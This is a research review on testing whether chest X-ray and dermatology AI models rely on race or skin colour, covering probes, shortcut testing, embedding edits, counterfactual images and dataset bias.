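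## How to tell whether a model relies on what it detects

Chest X-ray models encode race, and many researchers have taken this as a sign that their diagnoses are racially biased. The argument has three steps:

1. The model encodes race, because a probe can predict race from its embeddings.
2. Since it encodes race, its diagnoses rely on race.
3. Since its diagnoses rely on race, it makes more errors for some racial groups than for others.

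Kim and colleagues see this reasoning behind much of the work on fairness in medical AI, including methods that try to even out errors by removing demographic information from embeddings. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* is a recent example. It found that a chest X-ray model's performance differed between groups. To explain the difference, it compared a linear probe on the model with three experienced radiologists on 480 X-rays. The probe was better at identifying patients' demographics.

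The first step holds for nearly every chest X-ray model that researchers have probed, but the other two don't follow from it.

### What a probe can and can't settle

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain the difference between encoding and reliance with a toy problem. Each point on a chart has a colour and a shape, and a model learns to predict the colour from the point's two coordinates. They consider three arrangements:

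- Colour depends only on the horizontal coordinate, and shape only on the vertical one. The model can discard the vertical coordinate, and a probe for shape then fails.
- Colour and shape each depend on both coordinates, but in different combinations. The model has to keep both coordinates, so a probe for shape succeeds, although shape is no help in predicting colour.
- Colour and shape go together. A probe for shape succeeds, and the model may well be using shape to predict colour.

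A race probe on a disease model has the same limitation, because it can succeed whether or not the diagnosis depends on race. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. The probe is sensitive because the disease score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. If that sum tended to be higher for Black patients, a probe could use the same weights to predict race better than chance. A probe that did no better than chance would therefore be good evidence that the scores don't differ by race.

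Probes of X-ray models rarely fail to find demographic information. Glocker and colleagues probed four networks for race on CheXpert, and the table gives the AUROC for telling each racial group from the other two.

| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to find disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to find disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
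| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained only on White patients could not have learned a link between race and disease, yet the probe predicted race as well from that network as from the one trained on everyone. A probe would reach an AUROC of roughly 0.78 on these X-rays with any competent image network, so that score is not evidence that the disease model learned to use race.

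### Resampling, joint training and inspection

Glocker and colleagues then tried three other tests. The simplest was to check whether differences in error rates remained in a fairer comparison. They set each model's threshold so that its false positive rate was 20% over all patients. For the label "no finding", meaning that the X-ray looks normal, the rate among Black patients was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. A false positive on this label is a sick patient classified as healthy, so these figures look like underdiagnosis.

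But Black patients in CheXpert were on average 5 to 8 years younger than other patients, and the model tended to score younger patients as healthier. The researchers therefore resampled the test patients so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease rates. The false positive rate for Black patients fell to 20% in CheXpert and 21% in MIMIC-CXR.

In CheXpert, resampling did not remove the difference in sensitivity for fluid around the lungs. Sensitivity was 71% for Black patients and 77% for White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after it. The difference could mean that the model relies on race. It could also mean that Black patients had less fluid, which is harder to see, or that the labels were wrong more often for one group, and resampling corrects for neither.

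The researchers next trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. If race were useful for diagnosis, adding race labels might improve it, but the AUROC for disease hardly changed. However, an ordinary disease network might already get all the race information it needs from the image. Glocker and colleagues reply that such a network would then encode race about as strongly as the jointly trained one, whereas its average AUROC for race was about 0.17 lower. This is only partly convincing, because a network could use a little information about race without encoding all of it.

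Finally, they used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the embeddings vary most. In the ordinary disease network, the main direction separated patients with fluid from patients with normal X-rays, and the racial groups overlapped heavily along it. In the jointly trained network, the first direction mainly reflected sex and the second mainly reflected disease, while race appeared mostly in the third and fourth. So a network can encode race strongly and still keep it largely separate from disease.

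Even in the matched test set, though, the ordinary network's scores for fluid followed a different distribution for Black patients than for White or Asian patients. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models used race, but said their methods could miss a weak dependence. Sutariya and Petersen read the same work as showing racial shortcut learning "only to a minor degree, if at all".

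The same group found a case where stronger encoding came with larger disparities. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied a proprietary encoder pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, mostly from India. Sex and race were more visible in the main directions of variation in its features than in those of an ordinary disease network. Classifiers built on it were also 10.7% to 11.6% worse than their own average at detecting fluid in Black patients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar correlation between encoding and group gaps across many models. But the 2023 comparison involved only two networks, which also differed in training data, training method and whether the encoder was frozen. The proprietary encoder's classifiers were also worse overall, so its stronger encoding of race may not have caused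 the disparity.

### Shortcut testing

An experiment that changes only how strongly a network encodes race would be more informative than a comparison of two unrelated networks. Brown and colleagues designed one, which they call shortcut testing. It works as follows:

1. Add a second output layer, the attribute head, to a disease network, so that the network learns to predict a patient's age or race as well as the disease.
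2. Scale the attribute head's gradient, which is the signal that tells the training algorithm how to adjust the weights to reduce that head's error. Multiplying it by a positive number makes the shared part of the network encode the attribute more strongly. A negative number reverses the signal, so that training makes the attribute harder to predict. Zero gives an ordinary disease network.
3. Train many networks with different multipliers. Brown and colleagues used 25 multipliers and trained five networks with each.
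4. Probe each finished network to measure how strongly it encodes the attribute.
5. Measure each network's unfairness, meaning how much its sensitivity and false positive rate vary with the attribute.
6. Check whether the networks that encode the attribute more strongly are also less fair, using Spearman's rank correlation (rho).

If a network's unfairness comes from using demographic cues as a shortcut, weakening its encoding of those cues should reduce the unfairness. If the network encodes the cues but doesn't rely on them, changing the encoding should make no consistent difference to fairness.

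Brown and colleagues first tried this on fluid around the lungs and age, using the original chest X-ray collection, the version in which they had widened the age gap between patients with and without fluid, and one in which they had removed it. In the table, a positive rho means that stronger encoding went with more unfairness. (They report the age figures with the opposite sign, because they measure encoding by the probe's error in years, which falls as encoding gets stronger.)

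| Disease and attribute | Rho | p |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age, original data | 0.224 | 0.016 |
| Fluid around the lungs, age, gap widened | 0.668 | <0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs, age, gap removed | −0.116 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), race | 0.469 | <0.001 |
| Acne, age | 0.177 | 0.07 |

The first three rows show that the test responds to a known change in the data. They also show that networks can encode age equally well but differ in disparity. Among networks from which a probe could estimate age to within about nine years, error rates changed by an average of 47% per decade of age in those trained on the widened gap and by 1.6% in those trained without the gap.

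In CheXpert, the test found that the ordinary network used race as a shortcut when detecting enlarged hearts. Some of the other networks were fairer and just as accurate, so relying on race did not make the ordinary network more accurate.

For acne, by contrast, Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the unfairness. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest, and the ordinary network encoded age strongly. A probe's age estimates were off by 9.6 years on average, compared with 7.3 for a network trained directly on age and 13.3 for guessing the average age. The network also missed acne much more often in older patients. But the unfairness didn't change significantly with how strongly the network encoded age. The cause may instead be, for example, that acne looks different in older people or that the network had too few older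 patients with acne to learn from.

These verdicts rest on similar correlations in the same direction. A rho of 0.224 counted as a shortcut and 0.177 did not, so a weak age shortcut for acne remains quite possible.

Brown and colleagues say that their test detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how strong it is. The test may also be misleading for attributes like race, which a network detects through many features of the image. Training a network to make race harder to predict could weaken its information about body build or heart size, and the change in fairness might come from that loss. This is a particular concern when the diagnosis is an enlarged heart.

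### Removing race from the embeddings

Kim and colleagues edited the embeddings from their six frozen encoders rather than the networks themselves. They used 10 X-ray findings from MIMIC-CXR and 24 patient attributes (age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 illnesses in the hospital record). For each combination of encoder, finding and attribute, they calculated the part of the embedding that a linear formula could predict from the attribute and subtracted it. For race, this amounts to shifting the embeddings until Black and White patients have the same average embedding. They then retrained the disease classifier and measured how much its AUROC had fallen.

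| Attribute removed | AUROC of a probe for it | AUROC lost in diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation (irregular heartbeat) | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | <0.001 |

Removing age reduced performance by 0.012. So removing heart failure hurt the classifiers more than removing race or sex did, although the encoders encoded heart failure less strongly. How strongly an attribute was associated with a finding in the hospital's patients explained about half of the variation in the losses. How strongly the encoder encoded the attribute explained less than one additional percentage point. The choice of encoder made almost no difference.

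This is good evidence that a model doesn't necessarily rely on what it encodes, but it doesn't show that the classifiers detect heart failure and then use it to reach their outputs. Heart failure enlarges the heart and fills the lungs with fluid. Both are among the findings the classifiers detect, so removing "heart failure" partly removes the findings themselves.

Removing age from a model's embeddings could make it worse at finding glaucoma for two reasons. The model may be scoring older-looking eyes as diseased, or glaucoma and ageing may change the eye in similar ways, so that removing one removes some of the other. To separate these possibilities for age and sex, Sharma proposes pairing each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and nearly the same age, then repeating the removal within the pairs. Age no longer predicts disease there, so any remaining drop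 in performance must come from the shared appearance.

On one small collection of retinal photographs, removing age and sex information lowered AUROC by up to 0.09, but the loss disappeared when Sharma matched patients on age. In nine other settings, including enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, any loss that remained after matching on both age and sex was at most 0.005. The test can show that a model relies on the link between age and disease in its data, but not whether that link would hold in another clinic. Matching removes real differences in base rate, such as the higher rate of glaucoma in older people, along with any accidents of data collection. The results therefore don't justify Sharma's description of all these losses as shortcuts.

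Kim and colleagues removed only linear information, so a more flexible classifier might have been able to use what was left, even if their linear ones could not. A check with a non-linear method on five attributes gave the same ranking, and the losses for sex and race were about a fifth of the loss for heart failure. All the main results come from one Boston hospital, with many patients in intensive care. A smaller check on Stanford data gave a similar result for race but could not be done for the illnesses. The loss of 0.0015 for race is also an average over 10 findings. Race was associated mainly with a few of them, so the loss for one of those may have been well above the average.

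### Unequal performance without reliance on race

Kim and colleagues also tested whether reliance on race explains differences in performance. For each model and finding, they compared AUROC across White, Black, Asian and other patients, and the gap between the best and worst groups averaged 0.071. Removing race from the embeddings changed the gap to 0.070, and removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation as well widened it to 0.079. The encoder whose classifiers lost the least performance when race was removed had one of the largest gaps.

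Some of that gap is chance, and the groups' average AUROCs were close, between 0.752 and 0.767. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers in each of two hospitals and, after allowing for chance, found no significant racial difference in AUROC in any of them.

The false positive rate at a shared threshold, however, differed significantly by race in 107 of the classifiers at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other hospital it differed in 54, with a median of 6. Similar differences appeared with an encoder that had random weights, so a model can have unequal error rates even if its encoder has learned nothing about race.

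### Why the results can both be right

Brown and colleagues found that race was a shortcut for detecting enlarged hearts, while Kim and colleagues found that removing race barely reduced performance. These results are compatible, partly because Brown and colleagues measured differences in sensitivity and false positive rate, while Kim and colleagues measured AUROC, which can stay almost the same even when a model relies on race.

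A model's reliance on race can harm patients while barely changing its AUROC. Suppose a hypothetical model's scores follow bell curves of the same width for sick and healthy patients, with averages 1.5 standard deviations apart. Sickness is equally common among Black and White patients, and a fifth of all patients are Black. The model's AUROC is then 0.856. If the model also adds 0.3 standard deviations to every Black patient's score because of race, the AUROC over all patients falls only to 0.854. But at a threshold that gives White patients a false positive rate of 20%, the rate for Black patients rises from 20% to 29%, so many more healthy Black patients would be sent for unnecessary tests.

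The models also differed, because Brown and colleagues trained whole networks on the disease, whereas Kim and colleagues kept their encoders frozen. Training can strengthen a shortcut without changing the accuracy. When Sharma fine-tuned part of a retinal model on 420 eyes, its AUROC for glaucoma stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between its glaucoma scores and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On a larger collection, in which age was less closely tied to glaucoma, the correlation rose only from 0.11 to about 0.15. A network trained on chest X-rays could likewise come to depend on race, even though a linear classifier on a frozen encoder did not.

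The results are still hard to compare directly because one covers a single finding at Stanford and the other is an average of 10 findings in Boston. Shortcut testing also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so its rho of 0.469 could reflect a consistent but small influence of race. Running both methods on the same networks, and measuring error rates in each, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

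Tests often disagree. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a software toolkit, combines 13 methods for detecting shortcuts in embeddings. In trials on data without any shortcut, three of the methods falsely detected one every time. Its developers therefore look for agreement among methods, which is sensible, although methods with the same weakness can give the same wrong answer.

### Changing only the cue

The most direct test of reliance is to change the cue, keep everything else the same and see whether the diagnosis changes. This is a counterfactual test, and the lupus survey was one for doctors, since it changed only the race and sex of the patient in a written case. For an image model, the condition for not relying on race is

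$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}\mid do(A=a),\,Z=z]=\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}\mid do(A=a'),\,Z=z]$$

Here ŷ is the model's prediction, A is race, and Z is everything else that shapes the image, such as anatomy and disease. The term do(A=a) means setting race to a particular value without changing anything else. If the two sides differ, the model relies on race.

Nobody knows which pixels to change in a chest X-ray, so researchers train another model to make the edit. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel et al., 2026) uses a network that takes an X-ray and attributes such as the patient's recorded sex or the type of scanner, and compresses the X-ray into hidden numbers. To make the counterfactual, the researchers keep these numbers, switch the attribute and rebuild the image.

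Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, tested whether chest X-ray classifiers rely on race. They trained an image generator on chest X-rays, along with a component that removes information about race from the generator's compressed version of each image. They then generated versions of each X-ray as if the patient were Black, White or Asian and tested statistically whether a classifier's answers changed. On artificial data, where they knew which classifiers relied on the attribute, the test flagged 96.1% of those that did and 22.0% of those that relied on it little or not at all.

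On real X-rays, it flagged about 96% of the most race-dependent classifiers and 15% of the least dependent. But Ma and colleagues used their own image generator to decide which classifiers depended on race, so these figures can't show that the generator's edits are correct. Every classifier for fluid around the lungs scored as relatively race-dependent in both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and this was the finding for which Glocker and colleagues could not explain away the racial difference.

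Unrealistic edits can make a counterfactual test wrong in either direction. If an edit to race also enlarges the heart, a classifier may change its answer because it correctly detects the larger heart. If the edit doesn't change the feature that the classifier actually uses for race, the answer won't change and the test won't detect the reliance. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that a standard way of editing a finding in an X-ray also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex, and presents a method that reduces these shifts. An edit to race could likewise change the signs of disease.

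Ma and colleagues checked their images with two classifiers. The first, a race classifier, assigned 89% to 94% of the images to the intended race. The second, trained to tell real images from generated ones, did little better than chance when the race stayed the same and somewhat better when it changed. Ma and colleagues used only healthy patients in this comparison to keep disease from confusing it, so it can't show whether the edits preserve signs of disease.

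There is also reason to expect that the generated images sometimes change more than race, because the method assumes that race is independent of everything else in the image. If enlarged hearts are more common in one racial group, removing everything that predicts race from the compressed image also removes some information about heart size. The generator may then fill in a heart size typical of the new group. Deciding what should stay fixed is both a medical and a technical question, because the race signal in X-rays may come from body build, illness, equipment or some mixture of them.

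The test is easier to check with photographs of skin, because researchers can darken the skin around a mole and a dermatologist can see whether the mole itself has changed.

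## Skin colour as a cue in dermatology classifiers

A photograph of a mole usually shows the patient's skin colour, so a dermatology classifier can use it directly, without the faint, unexplained signals that reveal race in a chest X-ray. Experiments in which researchers repaint the skin around a lesion show that some classifiers rely on skin colour. But classifiers' higher error rates on dark skin may arise mainly because their training data include few dark-skinned patients and some diseases are harder to see on dark skin.

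### Repainting the skin around a lesion

Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, trained a network to tell melanoma from other lesions on 1,548 images from HAM10000, a dermoscopy collection from Austria and Australia of mostly light skin. They cut out 150 lesions and placed each on artificial skin in six tones, from Fitzpatrick type I to type VI. The network's classification changed in 19.8% of the 900 combinations. For one harmless lesion, the network's estimated probability of melanoma rose from 0.46 to 0.90 when only the background skin was made darker.

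The researchers retrained the network with extra copies of the training lesions on artificial skin of varied tone, so that background colour was less predictive of the diagnosis. The flip rate fell to 5.4%, and AUROC on ordinary test images stayed at 0.91. Random backgrounds that didn't match human skin tones made the network about as robust, so the benefit came from making the background uninformative rather than from training the network on what dark skin looks like.

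The cutting and pasting was rough, which makes these flip rates hard to interpret. Software outlined each lesion using heatmaps of the image areas the network responded to. On average, the overlap between these outlines and a dermatologist's was only 42% of their combined area. Some of the repainting must therefore have erased part of a lesion, which may have caused some of the flips. The retraining also used images with the same pasting marks, which probably explains part of the network's improvement.

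Mohamed Akrout, a computer engineer at the University of Tennessee, describes a related experiment in Fast Company Middle East's *Skin cancer detection tools powered by AI are improving*. Akrout's group trained a classifier on photographs of light-skinned patients, then digitally darkened the skin in such photographs and tested it again. Its accuracy at identifying melanoma "fell sharply", though the article gives no figures. (The group also showed a darkened mole to a chatbot.)

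The classifier's diagnosis depended on skin colour, since it changed when the colour did. But a classifier trained only on light skin had no dark-skinned patients from whom to learn that dark skin goes with a particular diagnosis, so it may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. Darkening the skin around a mole also lowers the contrast at its edge, and an irregular edge is one of the signs of melanoma. Akrout therefore goes too far in concluding that such a model doesn't learn to look at the lesion and that its predictions degrade to guesses based on skin colour. Rebalancing the data might cure a learned link between skin colour and diagnosis, but unfamiliarity with dark skin calls for new images.

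Cirone, Akrout and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Performance of VisualDx on Common Dermatologic Conditions*, tested a commercial diagnostic tool on 16 conditions. For each condition they used photographs of Fitzpatrick skin types I–III, photographs of types IV–VI, and photographs of types I–III altered to look darker. The tool was biased towards types I–III, according to HealthDay's *AI Model Exhibits Diagnostic Bias Towards Fitzpatrick I to III Subgroup*. Sensitivity also varied greatly by disease, at 97% for tinea versicolor and 23% for atopic dermatitis.

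### How training data link skin colour to diagnosis

MedCity News' *Study shows skewed dermatological datasets result in less accurate models* (2021) reports that Fitzpatrick17k has 3.6 times as many photographs of the two lightest skin types as of the two darkest. All 114 of its diseases appear on each of the three lightest types, but only 89 appear on type VI, the darkest. A network trained on this dataset therefore gets no examples of the other 25 diseases on type VI skin, and it can reduce its training error by never diagnosing them there.

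Dermoscopy collections are at least as skewed toward light skin. *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019) calculated skin tone angles for the healthy skin in two public collections and found that most fell between 34.5 and 48 degrees, which indicates light skin. Attia and Mukherjee drew on the whole ISIC Archive for a dark-skin test set of just 100 images.

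A classifier learns to use skin colour only if colour is linked to diagnosis in its training images; a shortage of images of dark skin isn't enough. Suppose a collection has 900 lesions on light skin, of which 180 are melanomas, and 100 on dark skin, of which 5 are melanomas (invented numbers). A network that ignored the lesions and gave every light-skinned patient a 20% chance of melanoma and every dark-skinned patient a 5% chance would beat one that gave everyone the average chance. The link would come partly from the real difference in melanoma rates and partly from which clinics contributed images and which lesions they chose to photograph.

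Skin colour is one of several background cues in these images. Doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so a ruler beside a mole is associated with melanoma. Attia and Mukherjee cite work by Bissoto and colleagues, who found that a classifier trained on dermoscopy images with the lesions erased still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists.

### Labels that differ by skin tone

The people who label the images can also introduce a link with skin colour. For SkinCon, dermatologists marked 48 signs, such as plaques, scale and erythema (redness), as present or absent in 3,230 photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. Developers use these labels to train concept bottleneck models, which predict the signs in a photograph and then base the diagnosis on them, so that a doctor can check and correct the predicted signs.

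Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, tested whether the labels depend on skin tone. They compared dark skin (types V–VI) with light skin (types I–II) within each disease, since the two groups have different mixes of diseases. For each sign they fitted

$$\text{logit}\,P(C=1) = \alpha_d + \beta D$$

Here C is 1 if the annotators marked the sign, α_d is a separate constant for each disease, and D is 1 for dark skin and 0 for light skin. The odds ratio, e^β, is the odds of a mark on dark skin divided by the odds on light skin for the same disease. For erythema it was 0.17 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.23). If annotators marked erythema in 80% of the light-skin photographs of a disease, this ratio would mean they marked it in about 40% of the dark-skin ones.

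| Sign | Annotators | Annotators, using a second set of skin type labels | Model, with predictions converted to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erythema | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Hyperpigmentation (darkened skin) | 6.19 | 9.93 | 8.94 |
| Hypopigmentation (lightened skin) | 4.50 | 6.28 | 4.37 |

Two control signs, papules (small bumps) and scale, don't depend on colour, and there was no evidence that their odds ratios differed between skin tones. Fitzpatrick17k contains many near-duplicate photographs. Li and colleagues removed them for the main analysis, leaving 2,217 photographs, only 242 of dark skin. The results hardly changed when they put the duplicates back.

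They then trained a concept model on the labels, without giving it anyone's skin type, and used it to predict the signs in held-out photographs. The model's odds ratio for erythema was 0.25 when they used its predicted probabilities and 0.17 when they converted those to yes or no.

The annotators probably missed some erythema on dark skin, where it is harder to see. The pigment labels may be more accurate, because inflammation more often leaves marks on darker skin. Li and colleagues checked the erythema labels against captions that other dermatologists had approved for the same photographs. If the annotators had missed erythema on dark skin, captions for photographs without an erythema label should mention it more often when the skin is dark. The odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.81, so the check was inconclusive. It used only 109 photographs, and the second group of dermatologists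 may have missed the same erythema.

The model's odds ratio doesn't prove that the model uses skin colour as a cue. A model that only looked for red areas would find fewer of them on dark skin and reproduce the pattern without using the surrounding skin. Li and colleagues say only that the model must get the pattern from something in the image, "possibly skin color itself". Recolouring the healthy skin in these photographs without changing the rash would help to separate the two explanations.

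Confident learning, a method for finding wrong labels, flags a label when a model trained on the other photographs predicts a different one. It flagged "erythema present" about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, and "erythema absent" only about half as often. Deleting the flagged labels would have removed "erythema present" more often from dark skin, where annotators had already used it less.

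### DeGrave's audit of five classifiers

Alex DeGrave and colleagues looked for any feature that could change a classifier's answer, without choosing skin colour in advance. *More than skin deep* (2024), from the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science, describes their method. They trained an image generator alongside a classifier to make pairs of pictures of the same lesion, altered so that the classifier gave a different answer for each. Dermatologists then compared each pair and noted what had changed.

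The five classifiers in the audit, including two smartphone apps, responded to the pattern of pigment in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture. Colour balance depends on lighting and camera as well as the patient, so the audit is good evidence that classifiers use the background and weaker evidence that they use skin tone. As with the edited chest X-rays, the generator may also change several features at once.

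### Lower accuracy on dark skin

The best-known evidence of a gap comes from Daneshjou and colleagues at Stanford, who in 2022 tested three existing classifiers on their Diverse Dermatology Images dataset. AUROC was 0.61 to 0.72 on skin types I–II but 0.50 to 0.57 on types V–VI, the darkest, which is little or no better than chance. The classifiers also did worse on uncommon diseases, which are usually missing from training sets. Fine-tuning on some of the dataset's photographs closed the gap between skin types, but training methods designed to even out performance between groups didn't do so without more diverse images. These classifiers are old, so the figures are a poor guide to current tools.

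Other studies found no gap, or a gap whose direction depended on the grouping. *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* fine-tuned networks on the same two collections, one with 7 diagnoses and the other with 136, and found no correlation between accuracy and skin tone angle. Both collections had little dark skin in which a gap could appear, and the angle measures skin tone poorly in such images. Attia and Mukherjee stopped using the angle after finding that many images it classed as dark were dark because of shadows, hair or the lesion itself.

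*Use of convolutional neural networks in skin lesion analysis* compared a network's performance by skin tone and by recorded race in the same patients. Two raters who didn't know the patients' race sorted the images by skin tone, and the network's AUROC was 0.80 on light skin and 0.76 on medium and dark skin. Grouping by recorded race gave an AUROC of 0.78 for White patients and 0.90 for the others. Non-White patients can have light skin, and some groups may have had lesions that were easier to classify.

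### Harder images or too few of them

Classifiers could do worse on dark skin without relying on skin colour, because the images are harder to diagnose. Daneshjou's group found that dermatologists also did worse on the dark-skin photographs, as they did in the quizzes described earlier. Part of the difficulty is contrast. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) studied networks that outline lesions. Their performance was only weakly correlated with overall skin tone (below 0.2 on most measures), but it improved as the colour difference between lesion and skin grew. A pale lesion on pale skin would then be hard to outline too, although outlining a lesion is easier than diagnosing it.

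Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, tried to control for the scarcity of dark-skin images by training two models on the same number of images, one on skin types I–III and the other on types IV–V. Both learned to tell melanoma from basal cell carcinoma. The University of Cincinnati's *Dermatology Times* (2021), a news item about the work, reports that the light-skin model was much more accurate. The task may be harder on dark skin, where basal cell carcinoma is more often pigmented and so looks more like melanoma. But the images came from online atlases, and the dark-skin ones could also have been poorer photographs.

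*Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022) found that networks trained on light skin did worse on dark skin and vice versa, so the difficulty of diagnosing disease on dark skin is not the whole explanation. A network trained on types I–II correctly identified neutrophilic dermatoses, a group of inflammatory diseases, in 31.1% of photographs of types III–IV and 24.3% of types V–VI. For squamous cell carcinoma, a network trained on types V–VI did worse on lighter skin. Psoriasis was an exception. After training on types I–II, the network recognised it in 75.3% of photographs of types V–VI but only 49.5% of types III–IV, although the German dermatologists had great trouble with psoriasis on darker skin. A diagnosis that is hard for a doctor is evidently not always hard for a network, though the choice of photographs could also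 explain some of the difference.

Paxton and colleagues found higher accuracy at the skin tones with the most training images, and they conclude that skin tone bias is the main cause of the differences in performance. Some of their evidence comes from the lightest category, where accuracy fell as the skin tone angle rose past 90 degrees and images became rare. But ordinary skin can't have an angle above 90 degrees. Such a reading suggests a photograph with a bluish cast (a negative b\*), so the networks may have been failing on unusual photographs rather than on unusually pale people. In another study by the same group, the gap in sensitivity between three skin tone groups was 26.0 points for one network and 9.0 for another, so the size of the gap also depends heavily on the network.

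Scarcity and difficulty are easier to separate for sex and age, which the ISIC Archive records for most images. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained networks on seven mixes of men and women and tested them on equal numbers of each. Networks trained only or mostly on men did worse for women. A standard network trained on 95% women and 5% men did about equally well for both, so a small share of a group in the training data was sometimes enough.

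With age, however, patients aged 50 or under had the highest AUROC whether the training set favoured the young, the old or neither. A lack of images of older patients can't explain that, so their lesions are probably harder to classify. Raumanns and colleagues ran no significance tests, because they had only five training runs for each mix. Skin tone may resemble age more than sex in this respect, since it changes how a lesion looks. If so, adding dark-skin images might narrow the gap without closing it.

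### How much of the gap comes from reliance on skin colour

If reliance on background colour caused most of the errors on dark skin, a network that relied on it less should make fewer of them. Attia and Mukherjee provide a small test of this, because they also ran their networks on the 100 real dermoscopy images of dark skin, half of them melanomas. They used the internal representation of the network trained on 1,548 images to score how closely each image resembled the training images, and by this score 63 were familiar and 37 unfamiliar. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

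| Training images | Correct on mostly light skin (342 images) | Correct on dark skin (100) | Correct on familiar dark skin (63) | Correct on unfamiliar dark skin (37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,548, half melanoma | 84.8% | 64 | 51 | 13 |
| The same, plus copies on repainted skin | 83.6% | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| All 6,998, 11% melanoma | 74.3% | 82 | 54 | 28 |

Repainting made the network much less sensitive to background colour, but it classified only two more images of real dark skin correctly. On the familiar images its AUROC was lower, at 0.68 against 0.80. With so few images, chance may have affected these results, but they don't suggest that reliance on the surrounding skin was the main problem.

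The 37 unfamiliar images account for most of the errors, and their lesions may differ from the training data as much as the skin does. HAM10000 contains mostly early, flat lesions, while dark-skinned patients are more often diagnosed with melanoma late, when it is thicker. Attia and Mukherjee argue that it is unfair to penalise a model for failing on images unlike its training data. This mismatch helps to explain the errors, but it doesn't reduce the harm to patients whose melanomas the model misses.

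The network trained on all 6,998 images classified 28 of the 37 correctly, so most of them were not too hard to diagnose. More varied training data may have helped. But this network also seems to label lesions as melanoma very readily. It misclassified 36% of a sample of its own training images, and only about one in nine of that sample was a melanoma, so it must have labelled many harmless lesions as melanoma. This tendency would raise its score on the dark-skin images if the other networks' errors there were mostly missed melanomas. Counting missed melanomas and false alarms separately would show whether the extra data made the network better at recognising melanoma on dark skin or only more likely to label any lesion as melanoma.

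## Demographic descriptions and skin colour in general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose chatbot can get demographic cues from an image or from a written description of the patient. Researchers can test each separately by changing one and keeping the other the same. In practice, users can leave race out of the description, but a photograph of a rash nearly always shows skin colour.

### Typing in a skin type

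In an experiment published in August 2026, Bhagwat and colleagues tested whether stating a patient's skin type in the prompt affects AI diagnoses. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all 656 photographs in Diverse Dermatology Images, each with four prompts that were identical except for the sentence stating the skin type. One prompt left that sentence out, one gave the type recorded in the dataset, and the other two each gave a wrong type. The models listed their three most likely diagnoses, and a reviewer who didn't know which prompt had produced a list scored it from 3 (the biopsy diagnosis came first) to 0 (it was missing).

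The table gives odds ratios for a higher score, compared with the prompt without a skin type, for both models combined. A ratio above 1 means the sentence giving the skin type helped.

| Skin type in the prompt | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's type | 1.16 | 0.95–1.40 |
| Wrong by one group (such as I–II given as III–IV) | 0.99 | 0.82–1.18 |
| Wrong by two groups (I–II given as V–VI, or the reverse) | 0.88 | 0.70–1.12 |

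None of these differences is statistically significant. Given the correct type, ChatGPT put the right diagnosis first for 25.3% of the photographs, compared with 23.0% when given no label. Gemini did so for 32.6%, compared with 31.6%. The ratios fall steadily as the label gets more wrong, so the label may have a small effect that 656 photographs are too few to establish. Bhagwat and colleagues compared each label only with no label, but comparing the correct label with the most wrong one would have been a sharper test of whether the answers depend on the text.

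A correct skin type label is likely to help little here, because the photographs already show the skin. The curators also matched the lesions on light and dark skin, so a model that correctly lowered the odds of melanoma for dark-skinned patients would gain little from doing so on these images. The experiment therefore can't show whether a correct label would help in a clinic, where skin cancer rates differ by skin tone.

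The labels furthest from the patient's actual skin type may have done some harm. Bhagwat and colleagues took the 97 cancers on the lightest and darkest skin and counted how often the confirmed cancer was missing from all three of a model's diagnoses. ChatGPT omitted 55 when the prompt gave no skin type and 63 when it gave the opposite one. With the opposite type, it omitted ten cancers it had previously listed and listed two it had previously omitted (paired odds ratio 5.0, p = 0.043). For Gemini, the corresponding numbers were six and five.

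This is weak evidence of harm. The researchers planned the comparison as exploratory and did not correct the p-value for testing two models. If one of the ten had gone the other way, the p-value would have been about 0.15. They also ran each prompt only once per photograph, and a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt. An omission isn't always a missed cancer, since the list could include a different cancer.

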